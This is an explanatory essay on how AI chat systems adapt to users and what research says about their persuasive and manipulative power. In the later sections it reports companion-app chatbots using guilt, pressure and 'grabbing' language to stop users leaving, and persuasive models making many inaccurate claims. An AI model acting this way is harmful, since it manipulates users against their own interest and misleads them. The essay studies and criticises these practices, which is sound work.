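# How AI chat systems adapt to a user's timing, language and disclosed needs, and how this influences people

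## How a chat system adapts to the person, and how that differs from campaign targeting

A chat system is software that people can converse with in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and many similar shopping assistants, tutors and companion apps each run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The operator is the company or person that deploys the system and sets its instructions.

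An AI chat system adapts when it changes its replies during a conversation in response to something the person said or did. A nurse and a nine-year-old who ask what a fever is will probably get different explanations, and a parent who mentions a sick baby may get another. Much of a chat system's usefulness comes from this adaptation, but it also lets an operator with a product or a cause tailor a pitch to the person during the conversation. Advertisers and political campaigns have tailored messages for decades, mostly through segmentation, which means dividing a population into groups beforehand and preparing a message for each.

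### How the model produces a reply

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that don't change during a conversation. So if two people get different replies from the same model, the difference comes from the text it received or from chance.

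That text is a good deal longer than what the person typed. For each reply the application typically puts together:

1. the system prompt, meaning instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see;
2. memory, if the product has it, meaning information from earlier conversations;
3. the conversation so far, both sides of it;
4. the person's newest message.

Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes a system prompt that opens every conversation in its Claude apps. The prompt contains current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. An operator's instructions also outrank the user's. According to *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instructions in the system or developer role take precedence over those in the user role.

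Chat systems can also use memory to adapt to a user. OpenAI explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". Its *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources including past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that goes through many of a user's chats and writes up what may be useful later, without the user having to ask. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two answers to the same request, for help planning a few free days after a work trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and the hawker centres. With memory, it suggests a bird park and a night safari because the user is a keen wildlife photographer, and cautions that hawker centres may not suit them because they dislike cramped seating.

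The model retains nothing between replies. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. Newer interfaces do this automatically, though OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input. The context window limits how many tokens one request can involve (128,000 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o). If a conversation exceeds that limit, part of it has to be dropped or condensed.

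Because earlier messages are resent with each new one, any of them can change the next reply without retraining. Suppose a man mentions in his second message that his wrist is in plaster, and in his ninth asks for a dinner recipe. The input for the ninth reply includes both the sentence about his wrist and the request, so the system is more likely to suggest dishes that don't need much chopping, even though nobody wrote a rule about wrists.

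A fact in a model's input can also have almost no effect on its reply. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, found this while building a chatbot that received heart-rate and pupil measurements from a virtual-reality headset. They varied whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, got the measurements and whether it got an instruction to use them. Judges detected adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, in 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and in 2.8% when it had only the measurements. Models probably need less instruction to adapt to ordinary sentences. They learned from text in which people answer one another, and "I'm frightened" calls for a certain kind of answer, while a pupil diameter does not.

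### Timing, language and disclosed needs

A signal is anything in the conversation that the system can respond to. Timing covers pauses, the hour of the day and the moment at which someone leaves. If a pupil spends four minutes on a fractions problem, a tutoring system can offer a hint where it would otherwise have moved on. A text model has no clock of its own, so the application must measure the pause and write it into the input, and that is a choice the operator makes. (A typed goodbye arrives without any such help.)

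Language means vocabulary, spelling, dialect and tone. Someone who asks about "myocardial infarction" is likely to get a more technical answer than someone who asks about heart attacks, although neither has mentioned their training.

A disclosed need is something the user reveals about their situation. If a woman writes that she cares for her mother and cannot leave the house, and then asks how to get fit, the system should suggest exercises she can do at home.

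A single message can reveal a user's time pressure, writing style and medical worry, as in "quick q, shift starts in 5, is it ok to take 2 of these". Sensors like those in the headset add bodily signals that people don't put into words and mostly cannot hold back.

### A menu of messages against a running conversation

In segmentation the choice of message is a lookup:

m = f(segment)

The campaign knows which group a person belongs to and sends the message it prepared for that group. Parents get the leaflet about schools and pensioners the one about pensions. In a conversation the choice looks like this:

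m_t = g(history_t, goal)

Here t counts the turns, history_t is everything in the model's input at that turn, and the goal is whatever the operator's instructions and the model's training favour, which may simply be to help the person with what they asked. The history includes the system's own earlier messages, some of which can be questions. If the system asks "Is it mainly the running cost that worries you?", the person's answer becomes part of history_(t+1). A campaign with a missing or mistaken label can't fill it in or correct it by asking the person.

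| | Segmentation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed beforehand | A group label for each person | None, since the system can ask |
| Speed of feedback | Days or weeks, mostly about groups | The person's next message |
| Distinct messages | As many as the campaign prepared | Potentially a new one at every turn |
| Open to outside inspection | Finished messages, once someone collects them | Some of the instructions; replies only if users share them |

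*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used ten attributes that suggest what data a campaign might hold, since they were chosen partly because real voter databases contain them. Seven were demographic, including age, religion and occupation, and three were political, such as party affiliation. None of the ten covers a voter's current concerns. Adding attributes does not necessarily help either. According to MIT News, a 2023 study of political advertising by Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several.

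The number of messages is the weakest of the four contrasts, because a campaign can now have a language model write a separate leaflet for every voter. An operator can also give a chat system a profile of the user in advance. This is profile-based personalisation, which means tailoring to facts about a person that someone held before the conversation began. Neither the leaflet nor the profile includes the person's reaction.

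It is harder to compare how easily outsiders can inspect campaign targeting and chat systems. A campaign produces its leaflets before anyone reads them, so a journalist with enough contacts can collect every version, whereas a chat system writes each reply during the conversation. Seeing the system's instructions would help an outsider, but Anthropic publishes only one version of its core system prompt for current models, the one for some chats with web search off, and its updates do not apply to the interface through which other companies build on Claude. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use, which he got by asking Claude.

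Even a complete set of instructions would supply only part of g. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (2026), Zinke-Wehlmann reviewed 28 studies on chat systems and "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people into purchases or consent they did not intend. Anyone can photograph a misleading button on an older website, but in a chat system the trick may lie in how the dialogue adjusts. Zinke-Wehlmann found that most existing detection tools cannot handle this kind of interaction. The review had a single author and covered a young literature, but the difficulty it describes seems plausible.

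### Rosenberg's feedback loop

In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI describes how a conversational system could try to influence a person, sense the reaction, adjust its tactics and repeat. He takes the idea from control engineering, where the standard example is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with the chosen setting and adjusts the heat to close the gap. In the persuasive version, the person replaces the house, their reactions replace the thermometer reading, and a sponsor's objective replaces the temperature setting. Rosenberg compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and writes that conversational agents could act more like "heat seeking missiles".

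In response to the objection that salespeople have always watched a customer's face and adjusted their pitch, he argues that machines will be more perceptive, reading tiny facial movements and changes in the pupils, and will store which arguments work on which person. He would have regulators forbid platforms from using people's reactions to adjust how they persuade them.

The paper makes a forecast and reports no experiment, and the thermostat comparison overstates how well a chat system can persuade. A thermostat measures temperature, which is what the homeowner wants to control, but a user's hesitation is not a measure of belief, because the user may be doubtful or may have been interrupted. Adding heat also reliably warms a room, whereas a chat system that detects resistance still has to find an argument that overcomes it.

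Wei and colleagues built a system similar to the one Rosenberg had in mind. Twenty-four people each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received heart-rate and pupil data at every turn and was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all the conversations that had a clear direction, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

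Those differences are large, but it isn't clear that adaptation caused them. Both versions were instructed to argue the opposite side, which is good design. But the sensing version received both pulse data and extra instructions to think about its tone, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The sensing chatbot was also more assertive and asked fewer questions, with about 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version. A more assertive chatbot might have done as well without a sensor. A useful test would have been to give the model another person's pulse data while keeping the instructions the same.

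### How much there is to gain from a better match

This example uses invented numbers to show the most that adaptation can add if all it does is match the message to the person. Of 100 people who might buy a car, 50 care most about price, 30 about safety and 20 about privacy. A message about a person's main concern persuades 20% of those who get it, and a message about any other concern persuades 5%. The last column repeats the calculation for a case where matching hardly matters, with rates of 12% and 10%.

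| Method | People who get a matching message | Won, if matching matters (20% or 5%) | Won, if it hardly does (12% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price message to everyone | 50 | 12.5 | 11 |
| Segmentation, right 60% of the time | 60 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Conversation, right 95% of the time | 95 | 19.25 | 11.9 |

If p is the share of people who get a matching message, and matching and mismatched messages succeed at rates a and b, then the number of people persuaded out of 100 is 100 × [b + p(a − b)]. Moving from segmentation to conversation raises p by 0.35, which increases that number by 35 × (a − b). The increase is 5.25 people when the gap between a and b is 15 percentage points, but only 0.7 when the gap is 2 points.

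Segmentation appears to add little in the table, mainly because half of these people care about price, so sending everyone a price message already matches half of them. A campaign that guesses each person's concern correctly less than 50% of the time would match more people by sending everyone that message.

The sum also depends on all 100 people being willing to talk, whereas a leaflet reaches them regardless. If everyone who declines is lost, the conversation falls behind segmentation once 28 people decline in the first world, or six in the second. But a conversation can also go beyond matching, for example by answering an objection or correcting a misunderstanding, and that could raise a itself.

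Early experiments do not show that conversation is much more persuasive than a single message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot and four interactive set-ups, though these are too few to settle much. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither tailoring nor interaction clearly beat a single generic message.

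### What the person does not know

Suppose a woman asks a lender's chat assistant about a loan and adds that she needs the money by Friday because her landlord won't wait any longer. The assistant lists a quick, expensive loan first. If she hadn't mentioned the landlord, it would have listed a cheaper one first. The lender can know this but she can't, which is an information asymmetry. She may be unaware of four separate things.

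She may not know that the system detected a signal. She could guess here because she typed the sentence herself. She would be less likely to guess if the signal were a pause, and she would have no chance of guessing if it came from her pupils.

She may not know that her sentence about Friday changed the reply, because she never sees the answer she would have got without it. ChatGPT can list the chats or files that contributed to a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Telling people that a system senses them does not show them how it uses the data. Halfway through their sessions, Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. One said afterwards that during the chat "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

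She also doesn't know whose goal the change serves. A quick loan might be what she needs if the alternative is eviction, but it might also be what earns the lender the most. The reply is consistent with both explanations, and she can't see the system prompt containing the instruction that would show which is right.

Finally, she does not know what the lender's assistant told other people. Neighbours who get different leaflets can compare them directly, but chat transcripts are harder to compare because customers ask different things and because randomness in a model's output causes some variation even between identical requests. An investigator would have to run the same conversation many times, with and without mentioning the landlord.

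### When influence becomes manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. Philosophers disagree about whether secrecy is what distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence and reserve "persuasion" for open appeals to someone's judgement. A manager who offers her staff overtime pay is persuading them, and one who threatens their jobs is coercing them, but in both cases the staff understand what is going on and decide accordingly. Susser and his co-authors argue that manipulation undermines autonomy, which they take to be the capacity to act on reasons one accepts as one's own. People who don't know that someone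 is trying to steer them can't weigh that fact or resist, so their decision is partly another person's work.

For Susser and colleagues, the harm of manipulation does not depend on a bad outcome. They imagine friends who know that you worry about your weight and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol before your night out. You stay sober, which you think is wise, but your friends have still manipulated you. Manipulation requires only that the influence be hidden, but Susser and colleagues add that targeting makes it worse, because an influence that fits a person's weakness is more likely to work. A chat system that adapts to disclosed needs is very well placed to target people in this way.

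The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that people are often manipulated openly. A father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though he has hidden nothing. An expert in online advertising sees more and more baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, knows exactly why, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, which implies that preventing it was the buyer's job. Policymakers then focus more on educating the public and less on restraining the salesman. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) gives some experimental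 support for his doubts that awareness protects people.

By Klenk's own test, someone manipulates a person when they want that person to do, think or feel something and do not care whether their method shows the person any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because manipulators can be very careful. He does not treat manipulation as always wrong; parents do it to small children.

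The two tests call for different fixes in a chat system. If the problem is hidden influence, the lender should tell the woman that her remark about Friday changed the order of the loans. Telling her is not enough if the problem is indifference, and someone also has to examine what g selects for. An operator who rewards a system only for completed sales fits Klenk's description closely, because the system learns to give replies that sell, whether or not they give the customer a reason to buy. Susser and colleagues' account fits this case less easily, because it requires that somebody intended the influence to stay hidden. Zinke-Wehlmann cites work in which manipulative behaviour emerges from a training objective such as engagement, even though no designer wanted it.

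Good doctors and teachers routinely adapt to people without announcing it, so secrecy alone cannot be the whole complaint. A doctor slows down on noticing that a patient is frightened, and a teacher who sees blank faces tries the explanation with apples. Announcing these changes would probably spoil their effect. Klenk notes that a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, and that this is not manipulation.

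The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that prints graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say no, because people can rely on a roughly correct assumption about why the pictures are there. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the public would rightly feel manipulated. The same reasoning applies to the doctor. The frightened patient assumes that he slowed down for her sake. If he did it because a drug company pays him for each prescription and calm patients sign more readily, her assumption is wrong, and she could not have detected this from his voice.

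## Political persuasion: a profile held in advance against a live conversation

"Personalisation" can mean giving a chatbot a profile of someone in advance or letting it respond to what they type, and the two call for different rules. A ban on political profiling would keep voter files out of the prompt, but it would not stop a model from asking voters what worries them.

Most of the evidence on whether knowing about a user makes a chatbot more persuasive comes from experiments about politics. Having a profile of the user in advance seems to help a little. The effect of responding to the person during the conversation is harder to isolate, because the main experiments changed other things at the same time.

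### Single messages written from a profile

To illustrate the worry about profiles, the University of Oxford (2024) described two voters: a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a college degree, and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished only high school. A language model connected to a database of personal data could send them very different messages about the same policy.

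In 2023, Tappin and colleagues targeted political messages without a chatbot. They tested messages on a sample of people, then used machine learning to choose the ones that worked best on particular demographic groups. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages. Each participant read a message tailored to their real attributes, one tailored to the wrong attributes, or an untargeted message meant to be as strong as possible. All three kinds moved opinion, but on average the correctly targeted messages showed no advantage over the untargeted one.

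Other researchers have found that targeting works. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky matched political ads to readers' personalities and found a small but consistent benefit across four studies. They estimated that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues reported that ChatGPT messages matched to psychological traits also affected attitudes and intended behaviour.

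These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the baselines differ. Simchon and his co-authors compared well-matched ads with badly matched ones, but a campaign that doesn't target would send everyone its best general message. In the earlier example of 100 car buyers, a matching message succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a mismatched one, but even perfect targeting would win only 7.5 more customers than a price message sent to everyone. The outcomes also differ, because Simchon and his co-authors asked people how persuasive an ad seemed, and someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their mind.

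All of this concerned single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) suggested that personalisation might be more effective in a conversation of several turns.

### Adding a profile to a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on an unusually large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, from small open models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In each persuasive conversation, they instructed the model to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, which took nine minutes on average. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference between these participants'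 final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers supplied personal facts in three ways:

1. They put the participant's starting rating, and the reasons the participant had written for it, into the model's prompt. In the first experiment this changed the persuasive effect by between −0.06 and +0.62 points.
2. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further, on about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people. Roughly half of these came with the person's rating, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. With this method, personal data added 0.02 points.
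3. They trained a reward model, a second model that reads the conversation so far and predicts how far a candidate reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Letting the reward model see the personal facts added between 0.35 and 0.94 points.

Averaged over every method and experiment, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.22 to 0.64. So the benefit is real, but it makes a chatbot only about a twentieth more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues got more from almost everything else they tried:

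| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal facts supplied | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | about 8.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |

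The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap between them to post-training, meaning everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on text. The gain from extra computing power is a projection from a line fitted across all the models. The gain was much less clear among commercial models, which each developer had post-trained differently.

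The best explanation the researchers found for these differences was information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies they gave the models, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Over all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Many of the extra claims were wrong, though. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

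The 0.43 measures what a profile adds to a live conversation, not the full value of knowing the person. Both groups in that comparison had a live conversation, so a model without a profile could still use whatever its partner typed, and someone arguing about a tax will usually reveal where they stand within a message or two.

That leaves two explanations for the small benefit. The model may have learned most of what it needed during the conversation, or people may differ so little in which arguments persuade them that knowing about them hardly helps. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second. The single-message experiments partly support it, since GPT-4 had no conversation to learn from and targeting still didn't beat a good general message. But the profiles in those experiments were mostly demographic, and a person's own reasons for their opinion ought to be more useful than their age.

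Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4, on topics that varied in how strongly people felt about them. Some opponents received sociodemographic facts about the participant. Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement afterwards than those who debated a human. They also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't tied, which appears to be the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%.

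That comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and also adds a profile, so it can't isolate the profile's effect. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, GPT-4 without personal data also did better than humans, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). This doesn't show that the profile made the difference, because the gap between a statistically significant result and a non-significant one can itself be due to chance.

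Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The 2025 paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the profile (p = 0.07, confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). Converted in the same way as the headline figure, this means that GPT-4 with a profile would win about 60% of untied pairs against GPT-4 without one, though the true figure could be between 49% and 69%.

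The debate experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from demographic facts, with no benefit, and with the 0.43-point effect. Its sample of 900 people was too small to distinguish an effect that small from zero. One comparison in the Levers study involved about 8,900 people and still had a standard error of 0.36 points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 0.43 points.

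### Conversation against a single message

The Levers study also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points and conversation by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation by 3.60 points more.

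This result may not be due to adaptation, because a nine-minute conversation differs from a 200-word message in several other ways. The person spends longer on the subject and has to state their own opinion, and the model can make many more claims. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers would have needed a group who had equally long conversations with a chatbot that ignored what they said, for instance by sending them replies it had written to somebody else. The mismatched replies could themselves put people off, but even an imperfect version of this comparison would be informative.

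The conversation's advantage over the message also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. Among those who answered, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, and the effect of the message from 6.05 to 3.00. These later estimates are rough, but the advantage shrank by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.02). Hackenburg and colleagues stress that over a third of the conversation's effect lasted a month, but so did about half of the message's effect.

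Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for either tailoring or conversation, even immediately afterwards. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, they ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on the teaching of controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting opinion in one of four ways:

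- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's demographics and politics;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. The persuasive approaches mostly moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

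In this design, GPT-4 had the person's profile for both kinds of conversation and for the tailored message. Comparing a conversation with the generic message therefore mixes the effect of the profile with the effect of live conversation. Comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message is fairer, since GPT-4 had the same facts for both, and these two performed about equally well.

This result is consistent with the Levers study's finding on profiles. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would almost certainly have missed a benefit of 0.43 points. The two studies do disagree about conversation, because Argyle and colleagues should have detected an advantage of 3 points.

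The most likely reason is that the British conversations contained more information than the American ones. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept their American conversations short, and participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on them. When the researchers had a model summarise the core argument each participant received, the summaries from conversations and single messages overlapped heavily, so people got much the same argument either way. The longer British conversations probably gave people more arguments than a 200-word message could hold. If information persuades people, conversation should help in the British experiments and not in the American ones, which is what happened.

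The choice of questions may partly explain why all the American effects were smaller. Argyle and colleagues picked two divisive subjects and averaged answers about several related policies, such as border spending, immigration levels and visa rules. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the specific position the model had argued for, and in their first experiment they chose some positions because public support for them was moderate. It is probably easier to shift someone's view of one proposal than their overall view of immigration. The studies also used different models and took place in different countries, which may also have contributed to the gap.

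Both teams also tried strategies that rely heavily on listening, and these did badly. In the American experiments, the motivational interview was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no clear effect. In the Levers study, "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views before it argues, was 1.53 points less persuasive than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties the argument to the audience's own values, was 0.78 points less persuasive than the same instruction. A model free to choose among all the strategies did better, but not as well as one told to use facts.

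These experiments can't separate the effect of listening more from the effect of telling people less, because the listening strategies did both. The motivational interviewer was told not to introduce any new arguments, and in the third Levers experiment the deep canvasser made about 2 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 22 for the model using facts. The results do suggest that a chatbot that listens at the expense of arguing is a poor persuader on political questions.

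The best evidence for adaptation may be the reward model, even without personal facts. It chose each reply by predicting its effect from the conversation so far, which is very close to the feedback loop Rosenberg described. With open models it added 2.32 points. It also led them to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim that would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain. Some of the rest could come from replies that suited the person better, but it could just as easily come from replies that would have been more persuasive to anyone, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Scoring the candidate replies against another participant's conversation would have helped, because any benefit that remained could not have come from adaptation.

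### Holding the chatbot to human speed

If chatbots are persuasive because they adapt unusually well, they should still be more persuasive than people when they write no more than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing minds. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

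In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6p more than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

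The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Because this gave the AI an advantage, the researchers added a version that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as the debaters did. They also invited the debaters back, and 43 returned to train with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

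At full speed, the AI beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points. At human speed and length, the difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed AI could still read and respond to everything people wrote, and it had just as many turns. If the AI had been beating debaters by adapting better than they did, some of its lead should have survived. The loss of that lead suggests that the AI adapted no better than the debaters, or not enough better to matter. It doesn't show that adaptation is worthless, since the debaters were adapting too.

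A shorter reply also leaves less room to respond to the details of what someone said. Participants felt less understood by the slowed AI, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it fell by nearly twice as much.

The number of checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was wrong. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

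More claims might persuade more people because each one adds a little, or because people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that more claims make it more likely that one of them is the argument the person is most receptive to. If so, a profile would add very little, just as a car seller who can cover price, safety and privacy in one reply doesn't need to find out which of them the customer cares about. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

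## Timing: companion apps that answer a goodbye

In the political experiments, making more claims made chatbots considerably more persuasive, while knowing more about the person helped little. A goodbye is much easier to interpret than a political opinion. When someone types that they are going to bed, any language model can recognize that they want to stop, but the operator may want them to keep chatting.

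That conflict is sharpest in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Chen and Hiniker (2026) point out in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that the companies behind these apps profit when users invest in the relationship.

### Why a goodbye is a usable signal

People often end a chat with a companion app as they would with a friend, by saying that they are going. This gives the software a chance to reply before they leave, whereas simply closing an app gives it little warning.

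De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for farewells in three datasets of chatbot conversations. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset, and in over half of highly engaged conversations. So most people leave without saying goodbye, but an app that responds to goodbyes will reach many of its most engaged users. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas saying his team chose this moment because it is "a very clear instance when the user wants to leave".

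### The audit of 1,200 farewells

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. Two people then independently checked the replies for six tactics:

- suggesting that the person is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something they will miss if they go;
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot;
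- pressing them to answer a question;
- carrying on as though they hadn't said goodbye;
- restraining them in words, for instance by describing the chatbot grabbing their arm.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, was designed for mental health and wellness and used none of the tactics in 200 replies.

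The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations each time, so the apps had only four short exchanges to go on, too few to learn what would make a particular person stay. The goodbye triggers the reply, which need not draw on any knowledge of the person. This is a very simple form of adaptation, like segmentation in which the only segment is people about to leave. An app with months of conversation to draw on could tailor its reply to the person, but the audit didn't test that.

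The differences between apps are harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which their creators may have deliberately made clingy. Chai and Flourish, which had the lowest rates, were also the only two apps the researchers reached through a programming interface instead of the ordinary app. Flourish does show that a companion can let people leave without pressing them to stay, but we can't tell from one wellness app which design choices made the difference.

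### What happened when people tried to leave

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then picked one of three ready-made goodbyes. The software gave a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral farewell or a line using one of five tactics. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

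| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Hint of something left unsaid | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint in words | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

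All five tactics beat the neutral farewell on both measures by far more than chance would explain. The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells boost engagement by "up to 14x", applies only to the number of messages, and only when the app hints at something left unsaid. That tactic averaged 3.60 messages, almost 16 times the neutral farewell's 0.23. The increase of 3.37 is 14.7 times the neutral average, so the paper seems to count the increase and round it down. The same method reproduces the paper's other two figures, 6x more words and 5x longer in the chat.

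The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) applied the 14-fold figure to "engagement" in general, which could suggest that people stayed 14 times as long. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic produced three to four additional messages and 82 additional seconds.

It was also one of the less common tactics. Weighting the five tactics by how often they appeared in the audit gives an average of roughly 1.5 messages and 56 seconds, or 40 seconds more than after a neutral farewell. Only 37.4% of replies on the five apps were manipulative, so the average would be about 15 extra seconds per goodbye if people on real apps behave as they did in the experiment. They may not, because these participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions, to a chatbot they had used for only 15 minutes,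 and may not have needed to leave.

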